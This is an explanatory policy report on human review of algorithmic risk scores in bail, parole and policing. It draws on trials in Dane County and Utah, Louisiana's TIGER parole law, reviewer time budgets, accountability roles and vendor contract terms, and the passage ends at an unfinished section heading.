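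*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they saw the assessment and 58% when they did not. Yet new criminal activity followed in 28% of the cases with the assessment and 27% of the cases without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The assessment also did not significantly change violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

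*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested accuracy more directly, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests. It counted a decision as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved without it, or released without bail someone who then misbehaved. Seeing the tool's recommendation did not significantly reduce these errors, though commissioners disagreed with the tool less often when they saw it (24.5% of cases, compared with 30.1% when they did not).

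The tool would have done worse by itself, as it was generally harsher than the commissioners and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail, especially on non-white people. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for when to show commissioners the tool's recommendation. The rule they found would have withheld it in the vast majority of cases and reduced the error rate for new crime by only about one percentage point.

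In Utah, the same tool was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a randomised trial in four counties. In 52.7% of cases where judges did not see the tool's assessment, they imposed cash bail even though the tool would have recommended release without it. The figure was 46.1% where judges did see the assessment. In about 5% of cases in each group, the judge released someone whom the tool would not have recommended releasing.

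Deferring more to the tool would therefore have meant more cash bail in Dane County and less in Utah. A rule like "follow the assessment unless you have a good reason" could make a state's bail decisions harsher or more lenient, depending on its judges and on how the state turned scores into recommendations.

The design of a trial can also affect its result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate several judges and study how a trial's design changes the estimated effect of a score on decisions. An agency that uses a figure from another county's trial should therefore check how the researchers assigned cases and judges.

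### Which judges improve on the tool

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied overrides by individual bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges had comparable caseloads even though the study was not a randomised trial.

The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, for example, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores instead. This avoids penalising a judge for being lenient. If a judge overrides the tool because he knows something useful, the defendants he releases should have fewer missed hearings and new arrests than those the court would have released using the tool's scores.

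When they overrode the tool, only 10% of the judges did better than it and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The better judges seemed to make better use of information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, for similar defendants, and didn't use its inputs differently.

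The two groups had similar years of experience and political affiliations, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court would struggle to identify its best reviewers from their CVs, and it couldn't identify them by counting overrides, because both groups overrode the tool at similar rates.

### Why the results differ

Most of the city's judges did worse than their tool, while Dane County's commissioners did better than theirs. Both findings can be right, because a tool can rank people well by risk and still recommend cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested how well the city's tool ranked people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as Dane County would have issued them, including how often they called for cash bail.

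The tools may also have differed in quality. Danser and colleagues found that Dane County's rates of missed hearings rose only modestly with the tool's score, which suggests that the tool didn't classify risk well there. Reviewers can more easily outperform a weak tool, as the arithmetic above shows.

Whether a reviewer can correct the tool's errors also depends on what the reviewer can learn about the defendant. Dane County held a hearing with lawyers. The Utah judges worked from a file containing the charges, a short sworn statement from the police and whatever criminal history they chose to look up, and nobody spoke for the defendant. In the robbery case, a judge could learn at a hearing that the man had missed court because he was in hospital, but a judge who saw only the file probably could not.

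Whether review helps also depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, suppose the 40 errors that reviewers caught would all have detained someone unnecessarily, and the 45 errors they added all released someone who then missed court. If an unnecessary detention is twice as bad as a missed hearing, review prevented harm equal to 80 missed hearings and caused 45. If the two errors are equally bad, review caused more harm than it prevented.

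Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated this balance for Dane County. When the outcome was a missed hearing, the commissioners clearly did better than the tool if one unnecessary order for cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as one mistaken release. When the outcome was a violent crime, they did better even if the unnecessary order was only 0.35 times as bad. The researchers could not show that the tool was the better choice at any weighting of the two errors between 0.01 and 100.

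Imai and colleagues add that a risk score predicts only what a person will do if released without bail. Some people will behave or offend regardless of whether bail is set. Bail stops others from offending and leads a few to offend who otherwise wouldn't. A judge who knows only that a defendant is "high risk" can't tell which group the defendant belongs to. Danser and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of people in Dane County would behave with bail and misbehave without it, so even perfect review of the score could have changed few outcomes. In Utah, the more harm one attributes to cash bail itself, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the tool's development, partly funded the Utah research.

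All of these studies have to estimate some unobserved outcomes, because a detained person has no chance to miss court. A randomised trial partly solves this problem by comparing two similar groups. Suppose judges see a score for 1,000 people and don't see it for another 1,000. They release 580 people who then behave well in the first group and 600 in the second. Since about the same number in each group would have behaved well if released, the score must have led to about 20 more unnecessary restrictions, although nobody can identify the people affected.

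This method can compare judges who have the score with judges who don't, but it can't measure exactly how a tool would do alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could give only a range. Angelova and colleagues had to use data from judges who released more people to estimate the missing outcomes, and their figures depend on that estimate being sound. They got similar results with several methods, which makes the finding more credible, but it covers only one city.

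### Should judges have less discretion?

If most overrides make decisions worse, a rule that lets every judge override the tool also allows many mistakes. Angelova and colleagues conclude that automating release decisions in the city they studied could substantially reduce misconduct without detaining more people. They don't recommend automation for all judges, because the best judges could no longer improve on the tool. They would prefer to teach the others what the best judges do and, where that fails, to find ways to constrain the least skilled.

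A court would find this hard to do fairly. It would need many cases per judge, assigned almost at random, before it could tell poor judgement from bad luck. A rural county with two judges could not collect enough cases. Even in a large city, the measure of skill depends on estimates of what detained people would have done if released, and a judge could reasonably object to losing authority on that basis.

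A more basic objection is that legal decisions have aims besides accuracy. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, so predictive accuracy was close to the legal aim. A sentencing judge also has to consider how serious the offence was and what punishment it deserves. Green argues that decisions like this, which weigh a prediction against other values, need human discretion even when the prediction is good.

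Defendants also have an interest in being heard. If the judge in the robbery case had to follow the score, the man's explanation that he had been in hospital would make no difference. He might more readily accept an unfavourable decision from someone who had listened to him than the same decision from a formula. Scholars disagree about how scores affect the legitimacy of courts. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes one view that objective procedures strengthen it and another that scores erode it by entrenching existing inequalities.

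But this objection doesn't excuse every override. A judge serves no other legal aim by detaining a low-risk man because a different defendant committed a violent crime last week, or by giving weight to race. A court can forbid such reasons and still let judges consider a stay in hospital or the seriousness of an offence. That would narrow discretion where the evidence against it is strongest, without requiring judges to follow the score.

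Counting overrides wouldn't show whether human review corrects the tool's errors, and a target for disagreement would reward bad overrides as much as good ones. Green found official guidance which warns that regulators should treat decisions as fully automated if staff agree with a tool too often. The warning is understandable, because a reviewer who never disagrees may not be reviewing anything. But if an agency believes its staff need to overrule a tool constantly, it should improve the tool or stop using it, as Green recommends.

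### Face matches and language models

Most of this evidence concerns simple statistical scores, and it may not apply to other tools. A judge who doubts a Public Safety Assessment can check the nine facts it is based on. An officer reviewing an AI-drafted report has to check every sentence, but can often compare it with a recording. Someone comparing two faces may have only the images to check, which may be why the London police trusted the software's matches too much.

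Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed 12 criminal investigators at a British agency about a planned AI system. One complained that existing tools produced many false positives. The investigators wanted users to review material that the AI might misinterpret and to validate its output. The study didn't test whether users can do these checks.

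The investigators wanted AI to reduce the amount of distressing material they had to look at, but a reviewer can't confirm that the software classified an image correctly without looking at it. The agency will have to decide how much of the material people still need to see, because reviewers who see only what the software flags won't catch what it missed.

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave a language model, Llama 3, the same facts about each person that the Public Safety Assessment uses, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Its choices were harsher than those of Dane County's commissioners and included more unnecessary bail. But no judge reviewed its answers, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have corrected its errors. Llama 3 also explained each answer in detail. If explanations increase trust in wrong recommendations, as some of the research Green cites suggests,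 a judge might find it harder to reject a well-written paragraph than a numerical score.

### How the county can check its own reviewers

The county can't run a trial the size of Utah's, but it can learn something from its phone calls. Staff call people whose scores are labeled "high", but sometimes skip someone because the interview suggested that he didn't need help. If they skip 100 people over six months and 70 of them come to court, staff might say that they were right 70% of the time.

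Staff would have done just as well by choosing people at random. About 30% of people with a "high" label miss court if nobody calls them, so about 70 of 100 people chosen at random would turn up anyway. Staff showed good judgment only if the people they skipped missed court less often than that. If only 15 of the 100 did, staff are learning something from the interviews that the score doesn't capture. If 33 did, staff have shown no ability to spot who needs a call, since chance alone would usually produce a number between 21 and 39. This assumes that the 30% figure is still accurate.

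The county can't check the opposite kind of override as easily. When staff call someone scored "low" and he comes to court, the call may have been unnecessary or it may be the reason he came. To find out, the county would have to choose some of these people at random and not call them.

The judge's decisions are harder still to check, because a person released with weekly check-ins might have come to court without them. The county can at least record, for every case, the score, the conditions the judge imposed, the reasons and whether the person came to court. If people labelled "low" who receive strict conditions repeatedly have nothing else in common except their race or a frightening news story in the week of the decision, that pattern is enough to show, without a randomised trial, that something is wrong with the review.

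## Arrange the decision so that the person can disagree with the tool

Some reviewers fail to correct a tool because they judge badly, and others because their agency has left them no practical way to disagree. The Council on Criminal Justice defines "meaningful human oversight" as review with access to information, sufficient time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. Authority to override comes first, because extra time and better information are useless to an official who isn't allowed to depart from the score.

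### How a Louisiana law took the decision away

Calvin Alexander was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges and had a parole hearing set for September 2024. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reports that he had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, prison officials told him in a letter that he was no longer eligible for parole, because a computerised tool had rated him a moderate risk of reoffending.

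Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built the tool, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), about a decade ago with a $1.75 million federal grant. Prisons were supposed to use it to find the people most likely to return and offer them counselling, therapy and job training. It mostly counts facts about a person's past, such as their crimes, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations. Alexander had once broken parole on a 1994 conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. Nothing he did in prison to rehabilitate himself could lower his score. That matters less when a high score leads to extra help, but under the new law he lost his hearing because his score was moderate.

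Before the law changed, the parole board could consider facts that TIGER left out and release a person despite his score. Alonzo Allen came before the board in 2021 with the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar criminal history. His warden praised his work on his addictions, one board member asked whether TIGER might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later, he was driving a truck and had not violated his parole. One success doesn't prove that TIGER was inaccurate, since many people rated "moderate" will not reoffend.

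The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) made a low-risk rating one of five conditions for parole from August 2024. The other four concern discipline, pre-release programmes, drug treatment and education. The current text, in the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, lets the head of the corrections department choose any "validated" instrument, without naming TIGER. That official can therefore replace the tool for everybody, but nobody can set aside its result for one prisoner. The same section requires the board to consider each prisoner's conduct, work and attitude in prison, but none of these can make up for a moderate score.

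The bill's author, State Senator Patrick McMath, argued that unrealistic applications were delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica found that the board's caseload had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Even if there had been a real backlog, the board could have used the score to decide whom to hear first. The Act instead requires the board to schedule hearings in the order in which people apply, as far as feasible.

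Governor Jeff Landry, who signed the law, argued instead that early release insults victims. A legislature may reasonably decide to reduce parole, and the Louisiana Legislature's *Parole ineligibility* (2024) ended it, with some exceptions, for offences committed from August 2024. But Landry's argument doesn't justify using a forecast that no one can challenge to decide which people already in prison can get parole.

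The board paroled 185 people in Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before, according to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026). It held 714 hearings instead of 1,785, and the share that ended in parole fell from 48% to 26%. At the earlier rate, 714 hearings would have freed about 343 people, so the drop in hearings accounts for most of the fall in paroles. The score isn't the only reason for the drop in hearings, because prisoners now also need three years without a serious disciplinary offence, up from one. ProPublica's *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* likewise attributes the fall in parole only partly to the law on scores.

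The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 158* (2025) has since extended the three-year disciplinary requirement to several other groups, including some people serving life sentences, but did not change the low-risk condition. Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the low-risk condition might be unconstitutional because it may retroactively increase the punishment of people sentenced before it existed.

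Even before the law required it, some board members refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score. Their habit deprived those prisoners of a human decision, but a habit can change when a board gets new members or hears a good argument. Other members never shared it. Tony Marabella, a former judge, told ProPublica that he cared more about what a prisoner had accomplished. Since August 2024, the law has required even members who share his view to refuse parole to anyone with a moderate or high score.

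An agency can create a smaller version of this problem without a statute, for example by setting software to close a case automatically at a certain score. It should therefore look for every consequence that an output triggers without a person deciding, and give a named official the power to make exceptions.

### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

No law stops the county's pretrial officers or judge from departing from the score, but the county still has to give them the means to do so and notice when those means are missing.

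| Condition | What the county sets up | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Officers see the answers behind the score and the court records that support them. | An officer can't say why someone has three points. |
| Time | The county sets a number of minutes per case and a daily limit on cases. | Reviews get shorter on busy days. |
| Competence | Officers train on old cases that contain deliberate mistakes. | Officers finish the training but still miss the mistakes. |
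| Authority | An officer can tell the judge that a score is unreliable without asking a supervisor. | Disagreement needs a second signature and agreement doesn't. |
| Freedom from penalty | Managers examine missed hearings in the same way whether or not the officer followed the score. | Only officers who departed from the score have to explain themselves. |
| Record of reasons | Officers write reasons specific to the person in every case. | The same sentence appears in file after file. |

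The Council on Criminal Justice's definition doesn't mention freedom from penalty, but its framework recommends whistleblower protection for staff who work with substantial-risk tools. That helps an employee who reports a faulty tool. An officer who only disagrees with one score needs a different protection, which is not being penalized for disagreeing.

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that probation staff may feel pressure to follow a tool's output even when they think it is inappropriate, and that departing from it in a high-risk case could expose them to organisational or reputational risk. Their warning draws on research on other public services, because probation in England and Wales does not yet have established systems of this kind.

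Based on the county's figures, if an officer recommends lighter conditions for ten people labelled "high" and chooses them no better than chance, about three will miss court, and each of their files will contain the officer's signed disagreement with the tool. An officer who chooses well might still have one or two such cases. If managers investigate only those cases, officers will soon learn to agree with the tool.

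McClory-Tiarks and colleagues also warn that challenging a complex tool may take technical knowledge that probation practitioners don't have, although their employer expects them to defend the tool's outputs. Training can narrow that gap, but the agency should also let officers disagree with a score without finding a flaw in the statistics. "He was in hospital on both dates" is a sufficient reason to set a score aside, and any trained officer can find that out.

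### Work out how many minutes each case gets

The county scores 400 people a month, or about 20 each working day. Suppose a careful review of a score before it goes to the judge takes 25 minutes.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the file and interview notes | 6 |
| Check missed dates, age and pending charges against court records | 8 |
| Ask the person or the lawyer about anything unexplained | 6 |
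| Write the reasons | 5 |

A full review takes 25 minutes, so twenty reviews a day take 500. The service has one officer for this work, with 240 minutes a day, or 12 minutes per case. Reading the file and writing the reasons take 11 of those minutes. That leaves one minute for the checks and questions that could reveal a mistake, which need 14. The finished file might still look as complete as if the officer had done them all.

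The county has three honest choices:

- **Add staff.** A second officer brings the total to 480 minutes. The service is still 20 minutes short, so it must find a little more help or leave out one case a day.
- **Send fewer cases to the tool.** One officer can complete nine reviews in 225 minutes. The judge would see a score in those nine cases and none in the other 11.
- **Stop giving scores to the judge.** The judge would choose conditions of release from the interview and the lawyers' arguments.

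If the county chooses nine cases, it should select them by something other than the score, such as whether the prosecutor has asked for conditions. Otherwise, the score would determine which of the tool's mistakes a person could find. Reviewing only people labelled "high" would take just 150 minutes a day, for about six cases, but 28 of the 64 people who miss court each month have a "low" label, and no officer would look at their cases.

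The limit also has to apply to each day. If 30 people arrive after a holiday weekend, one officer has eight minutes for each, even if the monthly average looks acceptable. Scores that only lead to a phone call can have a much lighter check, because mistakes there do little harm.

The 25 minutes are an assumption, and a real agency should measure its own figure. It can give officers old cases with planted mistakes and time how long they take to find the mistakes. It should also count the work that the tool creates for other people. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a trial in which Hertfordshire police used language models to write witness statements. Officers who took the statements had less to do, but disclosure staff and prosecutors had more, because they had to disclose every version. Brown argues that the Ministry of Justice shouldn't measure productivity only by the time a tool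 saves. In Hertfordshire, counting only the officers' time would also have overstated the time saved.

### Record a view before or after seeing the score

An officer who writes down a view of the case before opening the score leaves a record of what they thought without the tool. If the final decision differs, a supervisor can read the officer's reason for the change. "The records show a third missed date" is a good reason to move towards the score, while "the score was high" only repeats the score.

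The evidence for having people write down their own view before they see the tool's recommendation is indirect. Dane County's court commissioners disagreed with the tool less often when they could see its recommendation, so seeing it probably changed some decisions. But the researchers didn't test whether writing down a view first would have reduced the tool's influence, or whether reducing it would have made the commissioners' decisions more accurate.

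There are also reasons to show the score first. It can prompt the officer to ask a useful question, such as why a man missed two hearings. An officer who has committed to a view in writing may defend it out of pride. A hurried officer can write "medium concern" every time, knowing the real decision comes later. The county asks for a first view only in cases that go to the judge, limits it to two sentences, and lets the officer change it in either direction.

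Face matching needs a different version, because the examiner has no suspect in mind before the software returns its list. Before opening the list, the examiner can instead write down the distinctive features of the face in the original image and whether the image is clear enough to compare. These notes make it easier to assess a later claim that, for example, the ears match.

### Show the facts behind the score

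An officer can check a rating of "high" only if the tool also shows the facts behind it, such as two missed court dates and one pending charge. The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to present outputs as recommendations and to show staff the relevant information behind each one.

British criminal investigators asked for much the same in interviews with Nowack and colleagues. They wanted a summary of why the tool had reached its result, with enough context to understand it and key items to go back to. One wanted the tool to indicate when its result was uncertain, and wanted to still be able to decide manually. Another would accept a slower tool if it was more accurate, by which they meant that it understood context as a person would. In two interviews, ease of use was the most important quality. Two investigators said they would willingly explain their corrections or give other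 feedback so that the tool could improve. The researchers did not measure whether the features these investigators preferred lead to better decisions.

Explanations can also increase trust in wrong recommendations, as Green noted. This effect may depend largely on whether the reader can check the explanation. An officer can look up a missed court date in the records, but may find nothing to look up in a fluent paragraph about why a defendant seems risky. For complex tools, the Council on Criminal Justice wants vendors to supply plain-language reasons for each case. Agencies should treat those reasons as claims to test and require a link to the record behind each one.

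A label can also sway a judge without adding any information, as recommendations did in Kentucky. The county therefore removes the word "high" from the judge's screen. The judge sees the facts the points were based on and a sentence stating that 30 of every 100 people with two or more points missed court.

### Use one reviewer or two

Whether a second reviewer improves decisions depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that each reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct recommendations. Suppose also that the two work separately and their mistakes are unrelated.

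| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 64 | 88 | 124 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 16 | 2 | 86 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before overruling the tool gives the fewest errors in total, but it leaves 84 of the tool's 100 errors uncorrected. That could be acceptable for choosing whom to phone, but it would be a bad rule for face matches, where an uncorrected error can put an innocent person in a cell and a wrongly rejected match loses the police a lead. The EU's two-person check and Detroit's sign-offs both let any one reviewer stop a match, which makes sense if a false arrest is much worse than a lost lead.

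Real reviewers will do worse than the table suggests, because a blurry image that misleads one examiner is likely to mislead the next. If the second examiner sees the first one's answer and copies it, the agency pays for two reviews and still catches 40 errors. Two full reviews would also take 50 minutes in the county's service, so the time one officer has each day would cover only four cases. The county uses one reviewer for most cases. When the judge is considering the strictest conditions, it adds a second reviewer who doesn't see the first one's conclusion.

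### Ask for reasons when people agree, too

The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to record every override and the officer's reason for it, and to publish how often staff override a tool and why. For substantial-risk tools, it also recommends detailed decision logs and an audit trail of all use. Under these rules, officers must explain why they disagree with a tool but may leave only a log entry when they agree with it.

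When officers have to write an explanation only if they disagree with the score, agreeing is easier. Suppose an officer disagrees in four of the day's 20 cases. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes five minutes of writing, the four overrides take 20 minutes. An officer who is unsure about the last case of the day can finish sooner by agreeing. Agreeing also avoids leaving a signed explanation that someone could criticise later. The form therefore encourages officers to follow the score even though no manager has told them to.

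The county asks for reasons in all 20 cases. That takes 100 minutes a day instead of 20, and the extra 80 minutes equal a third of one officer's review time. The 25-minute allowance already includes this extra time, but a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut it first. A quicker method is to ask for reasons in a random quarter of agreements, chosen after the officer has clicked. Those four explanations a day would take 20 minutes. Giving reasons would then take an average of just over one minute per agreement and still take five per disagreement, so officers would still have some incentive to agree.

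When officers have to give reasons, they can fall back on stock phrases. To make that harder, the county requires each officer to give one relevant fact about the person that isn't part of the score or, if they find none, to list where they looked. An officer can meet the rule by writing "Phoned the hospital, which confirmed that he was a patient on both dates", but not "Score consistent with file".

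None of the field studies of judges' overrides varied the paperwork, so the argument for requiring the same reasons whether officers follow or reject the score is based on incentives, not measured results. The paperwork won't make a bad override good, but it lets a supervisor see what officers rely on in both cases.

A written reason also gives the defence something to answer. If the file on the man in the robbery case contains only the rating "high" and a record that the officer accepted it, his lawyer can't tell whether anyone asked about the missed hearings. If the officer has written "agreed, two missed dates, no explanation found", the lawyer knows to bring the hospital letter.

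## Name who answers for the tool, the decision and the outcome

If the lawyer brings the hospital letter a week late, the man has already spent that week in jail. When he asks what went wrong, the judge can point to the score, the pretrial officer can point to the judge, and the vendor can point to a line in its contract that calls the software advisory. All three answers might be true, but he still wouldn't know who has to put things right.

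An agency can separate three responsibilities before it uses a tool. One official answers for choosing the tool and keeping it in use. Another answers for the decision about each person. When a decision turns out to be wrong, someone must also repair the harm by correcting records, reopening the decision and handling any compensation claim.

People often confuse responsibility for the tool, the decision and the outcome. A judge can decide carelessly even when the score is accurate, or take care and still rely on a false record that nobody in the courtroom could have spotted. Correcting an error shouldn't depend on finding out who caused it, because someone in jail over a false record needs it corrected immediately and the inquiry may take months.

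### Give every role a name and something it can stop

The county assigns six roles.

| Role | Decides | Must know | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Whether to have the tool, and how many staff check its output | The written limits, the error figures and the complaints | The tool and the contract |
| System owner | Whether the tool runs today, and which updates go live | The current version and every condition for suspension | The tool, on the same day and without asking anyone |
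| Decision-maker | The outcome of one person's case | The facts behind the score and what its figure means | Any use of the score in that case |
| Technical monitor | Whether the results are within the agency's limits | Error rates, logs and what each update changes | An untested update |
| Legal adviser | What advice to give on whether a use or a contract is lawful | The law, the contract and any legal challenges | A contract that lacks the required terms |
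| Vendor | How the product works and which changes to offer | The product's known faults and limits | The release of a faulty update |

The county has two agency heads for this purpose, the director of the pretrial service and the presiding judge. Each role has a named person and a named substitute, so that someone can suspend the tool when the system owner is away. The technical monitor should not be the person who chose the tool, because that person would have a reason to overlook its faults.

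The Council on Criminal Justice also recommends naming officials who are publicly accountable for a tool. Its planning template has separate lines for who oversees daily use, technical performance and legal compliance. The template also covers when the agency would suspend the tool, but it has no line for who can order the suspension, so the county adds one.

The table omits the pretrial officer who checks the score because that officer neither controls the tool nor decides the case. The officer answers only for checking the score properly in the time available, but an angry public may blame the officer first because their signature is on the file.

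### Why blame falls on the person nearest the machine

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, and the indirect reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but plant managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

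In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Even so, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Elish doesn't claim that the operators were blameless. The plant's staff made the accident worse, and the safety driver may have been looking at her phone. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had spent months tracing the fault before the public heard about it. Elish leaves legal liability aside. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their news coverage, so the paper describes a pattern to watch for but doesn't measure how common it is.

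Rules can create the same pattern. US regulations make pilots legally responsible for a plane even while software is flying it (Slate, 2016). Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can have failed under those standards. A contract that describes a risk tool as "advisory" can leave a judge or a pretrial officer in a similar position.

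The county's officer had 12 minutes for a check that takes 25. Before blaming the officer for a missed error, an inquiry should establish what the officer could see, had time to check and had the authority to change. An officer who had the information, time and authority but didn't look can't be excused on these grounds.

An agency can also blame the machine. Fraser Sampson, a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, warned against this after West Midlands Police gave Parliament an account of a football match that never took place. He argues in *A New Year's resolution for AI* that whoever builds or buys a system must take responsibility for its design flaws, however independently it seems to act. For example, a police force that builds a database without a way to delete records in bulk can't use that omission to defend unlawfully keeping millions of images. He concludes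 that accountability begins before an agency buys a system.

Sampson is a director of Facewatch, which sells face recognition, so he has an interest in how much blame falls on buyers rather than sellers. But his argument holds for the agency's duty to the public. An agency that accepts responsibility towards the person it harmed can still claim its money back from the vendor.

### Trace one wrongful detention

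Suppose a vendor hosts the software that adds up the county's points, and an update makes the software count rescheduled hearings as missed ones. A 26-year-old woman has never missed court and has no other charge pending, but the court has rescheduled two of her hearings, so her score rises from zero to two points. The judge's screen shows that 30 of every 100 people with two or more points missed court. It should show the figure for people with zero or one point, which is 10 of every 100.

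The pretrial officer doesn't have time to compare the dates with court records. The judge detains her "in view of the score". Nine days later, her lawyer finds the letters rescheduling her hearings. The judge releases her, but she has lost her job.

The judge answers for the detention. The county's written limits bar using the score to detain anyone, so the decision would have been wrong even with an accurate score. The judge could also have asked the woman about the two dates.

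The system owner answers for the tool. The vendor had emailed a notice about the update to an address that nobody at the county read, and the new version went live without approval. Under the county's limits, the owner had to suspend the score that day. The service also had to tell the defence within two working days that a judge had misused the score, but the owner had assigned nobody to read detention orders. If someone had read the defendant's order, she might have gone home a week earlier.

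The vendor answers to the county for the faulty update. The director answers for giving the officer less than half the time the check needed. The technical monitor answers for not testing the update only if someone had told the monitor about it. If the contract let the vendor install updates without permission, the legal adviser should have objected. If the adviser did object and the director signed anyway, the director also answers for accepting that term.

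The answers depend on the facts. Suppose the judge had released the woman on strict conditions, writing that she "missed two hearings and could not explain why". That explanation would satisfy the county's rule on written reasons. If the judge had asked her about the dates and checked what she said, the system owner and the vendor would bear most of the responsibility for the false entry.

The county needs one person in charge of the repair, even if it holds several people responsible for the error. Otherwise, each of them can wait for someone else to act. The county gives this job to the director, who must explain the error to the woman in writing, correct her record so that the false dates don't affect a later score, pass any claim to the county's lawyers, and look for other people whose scores the update changed.

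### Write a contract that lets the agency do its job

The system owner can't refuse an update if the contract gives the vendor the right to install it. The Council on Criminal Justice lists terms that an agency should secure before it signs. The following table applies five of them to the county.

| Term | What the county needs | How it would help in the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Access for auditors | Its auditors and independent experts can examine the software, its documentation and its logs | An expert could show which update changed her score |
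| Updates | The vendor gives notice of every change, and the county can refuse one that alters the tool's risks | The system owner could keep the old version running |
| Data ownership | The county owns its data, and the vendor may not train models on it without written consent | The county could still examine her score after changing vendors |
| Indemnity | The vendor repays specified losses | The county could recover some of what it pays her |
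| Termination | The county can leave for convenience, poor performance or concerns about rights | The director could end the contract without first proving whose fault it was |

A vendor may call a change a minor fix and argue that the county's right to refuse doesn't apply. The county avoids that argument by keeping a set of old cases and reserving the right to refuse any new version that changes the score in any of them. The contract must also require the vendor to keep the old version running in the meantime, because the right to refuse is useless if the vendor has already switched it off. Security fixes should come separately, so that the county can refuse a scoring change without leaving its data exposed.

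Prosecutors and defence experts, as well as the police department that buys an AI tool, should have the access they need to audit it. The King County prosecutor who rejected AI-drafted police reports couldn't get error figures from Axon, although his office had to decide whether to rely on Axon's product. A police department can write this access into the contract when it buys the tool, but adding it after a dispute has started will be much harder.

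Data ownership matters most when the vendor's contract ends. If the logs stay with a former vendor, the county may not be able to work out why someone received a score two years earlier. The contract should therefore require the vendor to hand over the logs in a format the county can read without the vendor's software.

A small county may not have the bargaining power to get all of these terms. The Council on Criminal Justice advises an agency to look for another vendor, or reconsider using AI, if a vendor won't accept the required terms. Refusing a vendor's terms is easier if several counties buy together. The task force raises pooled support and lists of pre-approved vendors as questions for future work, so for now counties have to organise joint purchasing themselves.

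### What an indemnity can't transfer

The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that vendors indemnify agencies (cover their losses) for civil rights violations "caused by the system". But when a judge sees the software's score and then decides to detain someone, the vendor can argue that the judge caused the detention. That argument becomes stronger as the county does more to show that its judges decide for themselves. The county should ask for wording that covers losses to which a software fault contributed, even if a person made the final decision.

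A cap on the vendor's indemnity can also leave the county paying most of a settlement. Suppose the faulty update leads to the wrongful detention of 12 people and the county settles with each of them for $30,000, or $360,000 in total. If the contract caps the indemnity at one year's fees, $80,000, the county pays the other $280,000. If the vendor has gone bankrupt and has no insurance, the county may have to pay the full $360,000.

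Even an unlimited indemnity only moves money between the vendor and the county. It can't give the vendor the judge's authority to decide or relieve the county of its duties to the woman. The vendor can't apologise on the county's behalf, correct the court's records or restore the nine days she lost.

The Court of Appeal applied this principle to the equality duty in the South Wales face recognition case. The manufacturer, citing commercial confidentiality, wouldn't release details that an expert needed to test the software for bias. The judges thought the refusal might be understandable, but held that it didn't allow the police force to meet its own "non-delegable" duty. A force that can't find out whether a product is biased may therefore have to choose a different one.

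### Who may have to pay

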